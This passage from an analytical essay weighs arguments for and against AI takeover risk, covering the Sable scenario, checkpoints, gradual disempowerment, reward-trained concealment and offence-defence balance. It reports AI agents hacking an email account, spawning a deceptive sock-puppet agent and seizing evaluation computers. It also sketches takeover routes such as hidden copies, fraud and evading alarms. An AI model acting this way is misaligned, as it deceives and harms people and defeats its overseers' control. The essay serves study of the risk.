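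This is the strongest part of the defence, because it doesn't depend on an unlimited AI or a sudden jump in ability. If Bob spent twenty years rising through steadily more powerful offices, there would still be a first day on which he commanded the army. The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects AI failures to appear gradually and grow in size, but even a long series of survivable failures would come before the most important test, when an AI first has enough power to win.

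The argument is weaker as a guide to how likely failure is. The third step is only that a method *may* fail in new conditions, and many things keep working in new conditions. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares picked Newton's mechanics as an example because it does break down, and they grant that engineers who understand what they are doing sometimes get a space probe right first time. They think AI developers lack that understanding. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the state of the science and needs its own evidence.

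The importance of the final test, which can't be run, also depends on how close to it developers can get beforehand. Engineers who have flown rockets with half the thrust of a new one are much better prepared to launch it than engineers who have launched only fireworks. If better defences raise the takeover threshold, developers can test their methods on more capable systems while mistakes are still survivable. Bob's trial as mock dictator would at least catch him if he were too impulsive to wait for real power.

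MIRI's 2017 reply agrees with Cegłowski that people are bad at building things perfectly, and says that a sensible plan should not depend on getting everything right on the first try. Developers could, for example, give AI limited tasks or design it to accept correction. *The Problem*, a later MIRI document, says that people would have to solve many alignment problems "on the first critical try". The two positions are compatible, because a design that tolerates other mistakes must itself work the first time it matters. But it is surely easier to get one safety property right than to get all of human ethics right, and the simple division into Before and After hides that difference.

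### The story of Sable

In the book's main story, one company's AI crosses the threshold and nobody notices. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of details changed for a video about the story, describes two unusual features of Sable. The first is that it performs better the more machines it runs on, and 200,000 copies of it are less like a crowd talking than like brains that share their memories. The second is that most of its reasoning isn't in any human language, so its makers can't simply read its thoughts. The trouble starts during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, and the theft, the pandemic and the power plants follow.

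Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, they write that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, because many routes may lead to it. *Why did you pick this setup?* sketches some of the others. In one, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is never a breakthrough. AI spreads slowly through the economy, often doing things nobody quite asked for, and people find patches and workarounds. Things go mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday, when the world passes the point at which AI systems acting together could push humanity aside.

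The Tuesday version is a much better answer to the spherical cow objection than the story of Sable, because it includes weaker AI systems, earlier failures and a world that has changed. If companies and governments kept handing over control, the threshold might also fall, and AI systems could cross it without becoming any cleverer. But the supplement covers this version in only a few sentences. Objectors would still ask why the AI systems would act together and why none of them would warn anybody.

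Yudkowsky and Soares explain why Sable has no equals in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* They point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class when they came out, and that a small difference can have a huge effect. If a nuclear chain reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads on average to 0.98 new ones, about 130 are left after 100 generations, but if each leads to 1.02, there are more than 7,000. They guess that there is a similar boundary between today's AI and AI that can develop its own technologies, much as people crossed some boundary that chimpanzees did not.

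If the authors are right that intelligence has such a boundary, the first system to cross it would have few equals for a while. But the chain reaction shows only what happens if the boundary exists, and the authors mention that other companies did catch up with ChatGPT. They say their argument would survive without a boundary, since it doesn't matter much whether one AI or a collection of AIs carries out a plan against humanity. That is true if the collection has agreed on the plan, but the objectors doubt that it would.

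The supplement suggests that readers who find the story unconvincing write their own. Yudkowsky and Soares have found that optimistic stories usually make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a good exercise, and more objectors should try it. But nobody can judge whether a story's AI is unrealistically powerless without estimating how much power an AI would need to take over in that story's world.

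### Planning for the strongest opponent

Imagining an unlimited AI can also be useful to people who never expect one to exist. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the answer is something terrible, he argues, then the programmers have written something that in some sense wants to hurt them, only its ignorance and weakness protect them, and they should write a different program. To pass the test, an AI must stay aligned or at least fail safely. For example, it could pause whenever it gained a new ability and wait for a programmer to approve its use.

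Engineers sometimes load a new bridge with far more weight than they expect it to carry, for much the same reason. The case for testing this severely is stronger when the danger comes from an intelligent opponent. A lock that opens for one key shape in a million is safe against people who try shapes at random, but not against a thief who knows the right one. An AI that wanted to get round a safety measure would search for the rare case where the measure fails.

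*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes different reasons people have for assuming the worst and argues that people often confuse them. A security engineer assumes the worst because a real attacker will look for the worst case. A theorist may assume it because the worst case is often easier to analyse than a realistic one, which is a good reason but not evidence about what will happen.

Worst-case reasoning can justify rejecting a safety method, but it can't supply a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a monitoring system stops every AI below a certain level of ability and fails against every AI above it. Its chance of failing is the chance that the first AI to attempt a takeover is above that level, which could be 10 percent or 90 percent. The system fails against the strongest opponent either way, so that failure doesn't show how large the risk is.

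MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon respond aggressively. An estimate that high must depend on beliefs about how hard alignment is and how quickly AI will pass the takeover threshold.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's test is too strict even as a design rule. An AI that knew every fact would know everybody's encryption keys, so the test would rule out any safety measure that relied on encryption, although MIRI accepts that no computer could find a long key by brute force. A designer does better to imagine the strongest opponent that could really exist, which requires knowledge of physics, computing power and the rest of the world that the test leaves out.

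### Could people stop it along the way?

The philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that sceptics make in the press. One is that people would have several *checkpoints*, or chances to intervene, before a superintelligence could destroy them. Steven Pinker's version is that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would want to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

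Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

- People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the economy completely.
- They decide whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off if it becomes a threat.

They place every checkpoint after the arrival of superintelligence, except the decision to build it. They reject all the later checkpoints for the same reason, that relying on them would "underestimate the capabilities of a superintelligence". In support, they cite Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is much like the usual one.

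The sceptics doubt that a superintelligence could get past the checkpoints, and a definition alone would only assume that it could. But Swoboda and colleagues also describe how it might. It could make money by trading on financial markets, shape public opinion with persuasive messages and faked identities, and break into military networks through software flaws that nobody else had found. It could hide copies of itself in many places, or make power grids and banks so dependent on it that nobody dared to switch it off.

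These arguments are enough to answer Schmidt, who gave no reason to think that a clever machine would let people notice in time. But they show only that the AI would have the necessary skills, and its success would also depend on who opposed it. Superior analysis makes less money in a market full of traders with similar AI. A hidden flaw is useful only if the defenders' own AI hasn't already found it, and hidden copies need powerful computers that belong to somebody. Bostrom's definition compares the machine with humans without specifying what tools the humans have.

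So Swoboda and colleagues refute the claim that the later checkpoints would certainly work, but they don't show that those checkpoints would be useless. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to merely restating their position in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, where they consider a world with secure computer networks and strict controls on laboratories that make DNA. They suggest that the AI might start a cult or buy robots for a secret laboratory, but think it would most likely find a route nobody can foresee, "because the AI is a superintelligence and we are not". That might be true, but no improvement in the world's defences could count as evidence against it.

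The checkpoints might also come in a different order. Companies could automate most of the economy, and armies could hand over control of weapons, while AI was still well below the takeover threshold. People would then make those decisions Before, when refusing could still work and would not require outwitting a superintelligence. The decisions come too late only if superintelligence arrives before the automated economy, as it does in the story of Sable.

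Swoboda and colleagues think deciding not to build a dangerous system is more promising, but they doubt that people would do it. Developers may not recognise the danger in advance, because new models sometimes have abilities nobody predicted, and competing companies have reasons to play down the risk. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023, and developers went on to build more powerful models, some with internet access. Since the companies would not pause while AI still brought in fairly little money, Swoboda and colleagues see little reason to trust them when far more is at stake.

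## The case for catastrophe without an all-powerful system

Many people who worry about AI no longer assume an all-powerful system. Some also drop the assumption of a sudden jump in ability, and a few make arguments that don't require the AI to be misaligned. They accept much of the spherical cow objection and still think the danger is serious, though few consider catastrophe certain.

### Speed, memory and planning

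José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, noticed that takeover scenarios usually depend on an AI having abilities he found hard to believe in, such as building self-replicating machines molecule by molecule, improving itself over and over, or talking anybody into anything. The AI in his essay has none of these abilities and makes no revolutionary discoveries. Its weapons would look familiar to today's engineers, and it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist.

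Even without being all-powerful, the AI Ricón describes reacts fast, remembers everything anyone has made public, and plans more complicated strategies than people can. He compares it to Google's whole staff, if they could read one another's minds, forget nothing and think 100 times faster. He thinks such an AI could endanger humanity, given enough time.

In the scenario he develops furthest, the AI uses a stolen identity to register a company online and open a bank account. It hires an assistant to handle anything that must be done in person, and passes the founder off as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It invents extra employees on the company's internal chat so the real ones don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots are good enough to run the factory, the AI spreads production across several countries and tries to buy air defences,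 perhaps by bribing officials.

Ricón stops there, but the rest can be inferred. He assumes somebody has given this AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. He also reasons the AI would gain little from a plague while it still depended on people, but might release one after it had a power base of its own. A factory run by robots could be that power base.

Human fraudsters could already carry out every step before the robots, so the robots are the weak point. Ricón admits that without molecular machines an AI needs either human helpers or many general-purpose robots, and he doubts that it could design good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. The AI would also have trouble hiding. Just loading GPT-3, a model from 2020, takes about 350 gigabytes of memory, so he expects such an AI to run only in large data centres, whose owners guard them fairly well. Carl Shulman, who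 reviewed a draft, replied that an intruder could use a good deal of a data centre's capacity without the owners noticing.

Because the essay assumes a hostile goal, it gives no probability of catastrophe. It is more useful on the takeover threshold. Ricón observes that the same AI would be severely constrained in seventeenth-century London, but is dangerous now because it can rent computers and hire people without appearing in person. He concludes that AI's odds of winning aren't fixed, and that strengthening society's defences may be easier than making AI safe. Another reviewer, Ivan Vendrov, compared this approach to making self-driving cars safe by building taller barriers along the highway.

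### Dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries about the power an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever used it. He argues that it doesn't much matter whether the ASI itself goes rogue. The machines he has in mind outperform people at nearly every task, but physics, biology and economics still constrain them.

People want AI that understands the world as deeply as possible, because this leads to new medicines and materials. Some of the same knowledge is dangerous. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics possible and also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger. He fears there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. Bostrom calls this possibility the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Nobody knows of such a recipe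 today, but a superintelligence might quickly find one that would take people centuries to discover.

Some people would use AI to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks had limited success and killed dozens. AI could give such groups the competence they usually lack.

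Aligned AI offers less protection against misuse than against takeover. A company can train its AI to refuse dangerous requests, but an army or a rival developer can build one that doesn't refuse. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

Nielsen thinks that much alignment work makes matters worse. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge success, and that success helped set off the race to superintelligence. He isn't recommending misaligned AI, but he thinks people confuse controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it.

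The reply he takes most seriously is that people will solve problems as they come up, with AI to help them, as they have with thousands of other inventions. He expects this to work well for a while. But it requires institutions to adapt as fast as the technology improves, and some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

The argument depends on a recipe that requires little besides knowledge, and two of Nielsen's own examples are fairly encouraging about that. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but the material is still hard to get. Scientists were working towards *mirror bacteria*, whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of them gave up the work and published a warning before anybody had made any. But both cases involved scarce materials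 or rare skills, which Nielsen expects AI to make less scarce.

Even if he is right, a cult that killed most of humanity would not leave AI in charge, so his argument supports a higher estimate of the total danger but not of the chance of AI takeover.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, work out in detail a gradual route like the one in Grace's outline. No AI in their account has to plot against anyone. They call an economy, a culture or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they argue as follows:

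1. These systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
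5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

The second step is the least obvious. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly moved in a century. A café serves you coffee because you have money, and you probably have money because somebody needs your work. Similarly, a government that relies on taxing workers has to keep them reasonably content, and it would have less reason to care what they think if it relied on taxing AI companies instead.

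Companies would go along with this because those that insisted on human supervision would lose business to those that didn't. People might not object at first because they could be getting richer. Suppose human incomes grow by 3 percent a year for twenty years while the whole economy, mostly AI systems dealing with one another, grows by 20 percent a year. People end up about 80 percent richer, but their share of spending falls from 70 percent to about 3 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that ordinary people can't afford necessities.

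Adding weaker, aligned AI systems to the scenario doesn't defeat this argument, since AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask are driving the process. But a slow process gives people years in which they still have votes and property, which they could use to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds.

Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to undermine such efforts, and say that nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process. They may be right about the pressure, but the lack of a plan in 2025 is weak evidence that none would work. The fifth step would also end in permanent disempowerment only if the companies won the political fight nearly everywhere.

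*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could leave companies with fewer customers and governments with angry voters, and either might slow AI progress before AI could do most human work.

### Training for high scores

Paul Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he explains that by takeover he means AI systems with goals of their own would decide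 what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military.

His explanation begins with how companies train AI. They reward it for high scores, and training can reward a convincing fake as much as real help. When developers notice a trick and penalise it, the AI sometimes learns to hide the trick better. A more capable AI has more ways to cheat, and the people who check its work become obstacles. Eventually it might try to prevent anyone from ever correcting it. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano had already warned in September that this kind of training could push AI agents to seek power and conceal what they were doing.

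One example in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent tried to complete a challenge by posting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the person who maintained the software got in the way, the AI created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

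In another incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin compare this to a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The Claude agent did treat a person as an obstacle, but it had no apparent aim beyond its task.

An AI that cares only about its score on today's job gains nothing from having power next year. It would have a reason to take over only if it cared about its results over a long period, or had learned from many different jobs that money, power and freedom from supervision are useful. This is plausible, because companies want AI that can work for long periods unsupervised. But Christiano's examples support the earlier steps of his argument much better than the final step, takeover.

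Paul Christiano forecasts rapid improvement in AI without assuming it will have unlimited ability. AI is starting to do AI research, and each advance could speed up the next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance that within a year companies will produce AI much better than people at almost everything. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that in four years there could be billions of systems that outperform the best humans and think far faster.

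Barnett and colleagues' complaint about unfalsifiable theories doesn't apply to these forecasts, because anyone will be able to see whether they came true. The probability of takeover is harder to check. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and any number is a subjective opinion. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would expect something like a 50% chance of takeover. He hopes the actual risk is much lower, but thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic responses from governments.

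Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. By November he had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50 percent to about two thirds. Outsiders can't examine all the evidence. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

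### Serious but not certain

Others who accept that AI might take over spend more of their effort arguing against near certainty. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* explains how alignment could succeed despite the problem of Before and After. Its author thinks developers can avoid a sudden change in what an AI is able to do:

1. They train an AI to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a person about a year.
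2. They ask it to build a successor that people can trust with two-year tasks.
3. The successor builds a more capable and more trustworthy system, and so on.

No system in this chain has to align another that is much more capable than itself. The first one only has to follow instructions on tasks like those in its training, and doesn't have to be trustworthy enough to rule the world. The evidence offered is that instruction-following already spreads well beyond what developers teach. Models that learn to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them when programming and when answering in other languages.

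Each step in the chain must be very likely to preserve alignment. If each step has a 99 percent chance of doing so, ten steps have about a 90 percent chance. At 95 percent per step, the chance drops to about 60 percent. The chance per step would rise if each generation followed instructions better than the last, as the author hopes, and fall if each generation were better at hiding its tricks, as Christiano's argument suggests.

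Critics in the comments objected that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and that checking whether a change makes an AI more trustworthy is much harder than checking whether a program works. They also compared doubts about catastrophe to uncertainty about the last digit of the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone who hasn't thought about it might consider every digit equally likely, but the last digit has to be 0 because one of the numbers is 10. The critics argued that doubts about catastrophe disappear in the same way once a person understands the argument. But anybody can check the proof about the last digit in a few seconds. Well-informed people have studied the argument for catastrophe carefully and still reject some of its steps, so it can't justify the same confidence.

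Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to stay in control of AI systems that may be misaligned. In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he recommended it to general readers for its explanation of why AI might become misaligned. He wasn't persuaded of its main claim, because he thought Yudkowsky and Soares left crucial counterarguments unanswered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He denies that anyone can show from first principles that powerful AI will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people, but he still regards misalignment as a real risk because training is unpredictable and can go wrong in strange ways. Amodei has an obvious commercial interest in people not seeing his products as deadly, but Shlegeris does not sell AI.

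### Multiplying the ways to survive

The author of the post concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments fit any probability of takeover from 10 to 90 percent, which is too wide a range to be much use. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest a way to make such estimates more systematic. They are philosophers, and they ask how humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years. They find four main ways:

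- *Technical plateau*: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- *Alignment*: very powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- *Oversight*: very powerful AI wants to destroy us, but people can reliably detect this and disable it.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so

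P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails).

Each probability assumes that the earlier ways of surviving have already failed. "Doom" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of any meaningful choice over our own lives. It doesn't include a world in which AI governs but leaves people mostly free, so some takeovers count as survival. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people, who give each way of surviving these chances of success:

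| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each way of surviving nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and as a result their estimates of the chance of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and think the chance of doom is at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75 percent chance, if neither plateau happens, to get the chance of doom down to 5 percent, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

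The method provides no way to choose the probabilities, and the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. A pessimist who listed eight ways to survive and gave each a 10 percent chance would get 43 percent instead of 66.

Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight also relies partly on the spherical cow. They argue that arbitrarily powerful AI would require arbitrarily reliable safety measures, and that small risks accumulate over thousands of years. A risk of 0.1 percent a year does add up to about 63 percent over a thousand years. But if the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade as defences improved, the total would never exceed about 18 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so smoothly. They expect danger to outpace safety at times, and one such period might be enough to destroy us.

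Their formula also makes near certainty of doom hard to justify. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so a 98 percent chance of doom requires giving each way of surviving at most a 2 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what happens *if* somebody builds a superintelligence, so the plateaus don't count against it. But even a 10 percent chance of successful oversight would limit their probability of doom to 90 percent.

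Now add what the objectors say is missing, starting from the pessimist's figures. Earlier AI failures belong under the cultural plateau, because accidents could persuade people to support a ban. Suppose they raise its chance from 10 to 30 percent. Weaker, aligned AI systems belong under oversight, and suppose they raise its chance from 10 to 50 percent. Better technology has no place of its own in the scheme, so give it a fifth factor, with a 20 percent chance of stopping an AI that has got past everything else. The result is

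0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.23.

The chance of doom falls from 66 percent to 23 percent. I made up these figures to give a sense of scale. For the pessimist's estimate to fall below 5 percent, the ban, oversight and better technology would each need a slightly more than 60 percent chance of working.

The oversight figure is the most doubtful, because it applies only in worlds where alignment has already failed. If developers built the defending systems with the same flawed methods as the dangerous one, the defenders may well be misaligned too, a problem called *correlated misalignment*. If this cancels the benefit of the defending systems, the chance that oversight succeeds falls back to 10 percent and the chance of doom rises from 23 percent to 41 percent.

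## Would weaker, aligned AI systems hold a dangerous one in check?

In the pessimist's revised estimate, AI systems used for defense made more difference than a ban or better technology did, provided they didn't share the dangerous system's flaws.

### Power compared with everybody else's

Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) uses North Korea to argue that weaker, aligned AI systems could hold a dangerous one in check. Barak, who teaches at Harvard and works at OpenAI, calls Kim Jong Un one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. Kim's country has, by some estimates, more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and probably biological and chemical weapons too. With these weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in national income per person.

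Barak concludes that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its *relative* power, so no level of intelligence guarantees catastrophe by itself. He accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity if it wanted to. But he compares that scenario to placing a nuclear-armed state in the world of 1825.

He makes the comparison more exact by treating intelligence as roughly proportional to *compute*, the computing power that AI systems run on. The world can use compute for attack, for defence, or for neutral work such as making money. Order survives today because societies spend far more on policing, defence and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so order could survive as long as defenders keep a large enough lead.

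How large the lead must be depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much defenders must spend to stop an attack, relative to what the attacker spends. If this ratio is *r*, and the two sides have compute *A* and *D*, the defenders hold out when

*D* > *r* × *A*.

Barak accepts that *r* may be well above 1, but not that it is infinite. He thinks 5,000 biologists trying to foresee attacks would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much harm as possible. If *r* were 100, the defense would hold only if attackers used less than about 1 percent of the two sides' combined compute.

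Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, replied that the ratio for mirror bacteria could be well over 100. Antibiotics might keep people alive for a while, but the bacteria could also kill most large plants, and he knows of no clear plan for saving the plants. Another participant in the discussion thought that mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and that people could eventually counter them. Barak answered that he is not a biologist and isn't sure that a lack of intelligence is what limits either side, so the ratio his argument most depends on is still a guess.

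He does offer some historical examples, arguing that more intelligence would have helped the defenders most at Pearl Harbor, on 9/11 and on October 7th. It might also have deterred the attackers, who mostly failed to advance their own aims and would have foreseen this if they had calculated better. A clever AI that expected to fail might hold back for the same reason, but it would also be better than those attackers at finding a plan that worked.

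Barak says people should be able to contain misaligned AI if aligned systems have an advantage over it like that of the United States over North Korea. He doesn't think a balance like the one between the United States and Russia would be enough. He doesn't claim that aligned systems will have such a large advantage, and one reader asked whether he expects them to, since the argument lowers the risk only if they do.

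### Reaching the last survivors

Barak also thinks that attacks get disproportionately harder as they get bigger. He expects a graph of damage against the attacker's effort to form a *sigmoid*, or S-shaped curve. Small efforts do little damage, the middle of the curve rises steeply, and the top flattens out because the last people are the hardest to reach. A better weapon reduces the effort needed for every level of damage, but the curve still flattens at the top.

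He gives no formula, but a simple curve of this shape is

share killed = *E*ⁿ / (*E*ⁿ + *k*ⁿ),

where *E* is the effort, *k* is the effort needed to kill half of humanity, and *n* sets how steep the curve is. Barak guesses that killing 99 percent of people takes at least ten times as much effort as killing 90 percent, which corresponds to an *n* of about 1. Greenblatt guesses that it takes about twice as much, which corresponds to an *n* of about 3.5. On the first curve, leaving nobody alive takes billions of times as much effort as killing half. On the second it takes about 700 times as much. Two guesses that sound fairly close therefore give very different chances of extinction.

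Greenblatt's more important objection is that an AI can take over without killing everyone. If an AI controls 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 percent of everyone else's, it has about twice as much as all its remaining opponents together and can outgrow them. The flat top of the curve therefore protects people from extinction much better than from losing control. Greenblatt thinks that an AI that took over probably wouldn't kill literally everyone, and that people could possibly win a war even against an AI substantially more capable than humans. But he adds that a victory in which 90 percent of people died would be little comfort to most people.

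### Many threats at once

The defenders' lead also has to be large enough to counter every weapon the attackers might use. Aaron Scher, replying to Barak, expects superintelligent systems to bring about a hundred years of technological progress in five years, including many lethal inventions, and he expects aligned AI to fail against at least one of them. The possible dangers he lists include nuclear and biological weapons, mirror bacteria and tiny self-copying robots. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with a few very close calls, and he doubts it would survive several more such technologies in quick succession.

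If defenders have the same chance *p* of stopping each threat, and the outcomes are independent, they stop all *n* threats with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of stopping each threat | 1 threat | 5 threats | 10 threats | 20 threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Success against one threat is unlikely to be independent of success against the others. Good air filters would protect people from many different germs, and a hidden flaw in the defending AI might make it fail against everything. If defenders have a 90 percent chance of stopping each of five threats, their chance of stopping all five is 59 percent if the outcomes are independent, and 90 percent if they always succeed or fail together. If stopping one threat uses up what defenders need for the next, the chance can fall as low as 50 percent,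 because five risks of 10 percent can't add up to more than that. At 99 percent each, the range is only 95 to 99 percent. How good the defenders are at stopping each threat matters much more than whether the threats are independent.

Barak would expect the chance of stopping each threat to be high, because aligned systems with far more compute should discover a dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. He thought Scher was assuming an infinite offence-defence ratio, which Scher denied. Scher gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. A finite amount of intelligence and equipment would have been enough to stop it, but people at the time could not have produced that much in a few years.

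The same arithmetic can work against an attacker. Barak quotes a former colleague, the computer scientist Butler Lampson, as saying that alarms, not locks, protect houses from burglars. Someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of an AI that refuses to give them needs to succeed only once, but a plotter has to avoid detection at every step. If a plot takes 50 steps and each has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the plotter gets through unnoticed only about 8 percent of the time.

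A warning is useful only if somebody can respond in time. Barak cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as evidence that governments can act quickly and drastically. A reader answered that those measures worked only because the virus was not deadlier, and that the response cost far more than it would cost to create such a virus. Scher thinks the only defence against the worst threats may be to stop anyone from starting, perhaps through mass surveillance. Barak worries about how such surveillance could coexist with privacy.

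### One flaw in every system

The scenarios so far have involved trustworthy defenders. Another commenter on Barak's post pointed out that a population of AI systems would be much less varied than a population of people, because the most powerful one could copy itself until it occupied most of the world's compute. Correlated misalignment could therefore turn a large majority of the defenders into attackers.

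The correlation is strongest inside a company, where every copy of a model has the same flaws, and weaker between companies. One participant expected different firms to produce AI with different values, partly because each firm uses its own AI-written training data. But firms also share methods. If Paul Christiano is right that training for high scores teaches AI to cheat and conceal, every company that trains this way has the same problem, whatever data it uses.

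*We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that developers will try only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, because training a leading model is extremely expensive and later models build on earlier ones. On this view, the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. If so, a dangerous system is less likely to be wholly alien, and more of what people learn from today's models will apply to it, but it would also be closely related to the AI systems meant to hold it in check.

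Variety has a cost as well. In a separate argument, Scher compares each new project to build human-level AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws. Suppose there are ten projects and each has a 5 percent chance of producing a misaligned system:

- If the projects fail independently, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is about 40 percent, but the other systems are almost certainly there to oppose it.
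- If they all succeed or all fail together, the chance that any system is misaligned is only 5 percent, but in that case nobody has an aligned one.

Ten varied projects are therefore safer than ten identical ones only if a misaligned minority would win less than about one time in eight, since 5 percent is an eighth of 40 percent. Scher believes attackers have the advantage, so he wants few projects under tight control. Barak, who believes a dominant majority can keep order, has more reason to want many. They could want opposite policies even if they agreed about how often alignment fails.

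### Guards that take the other side

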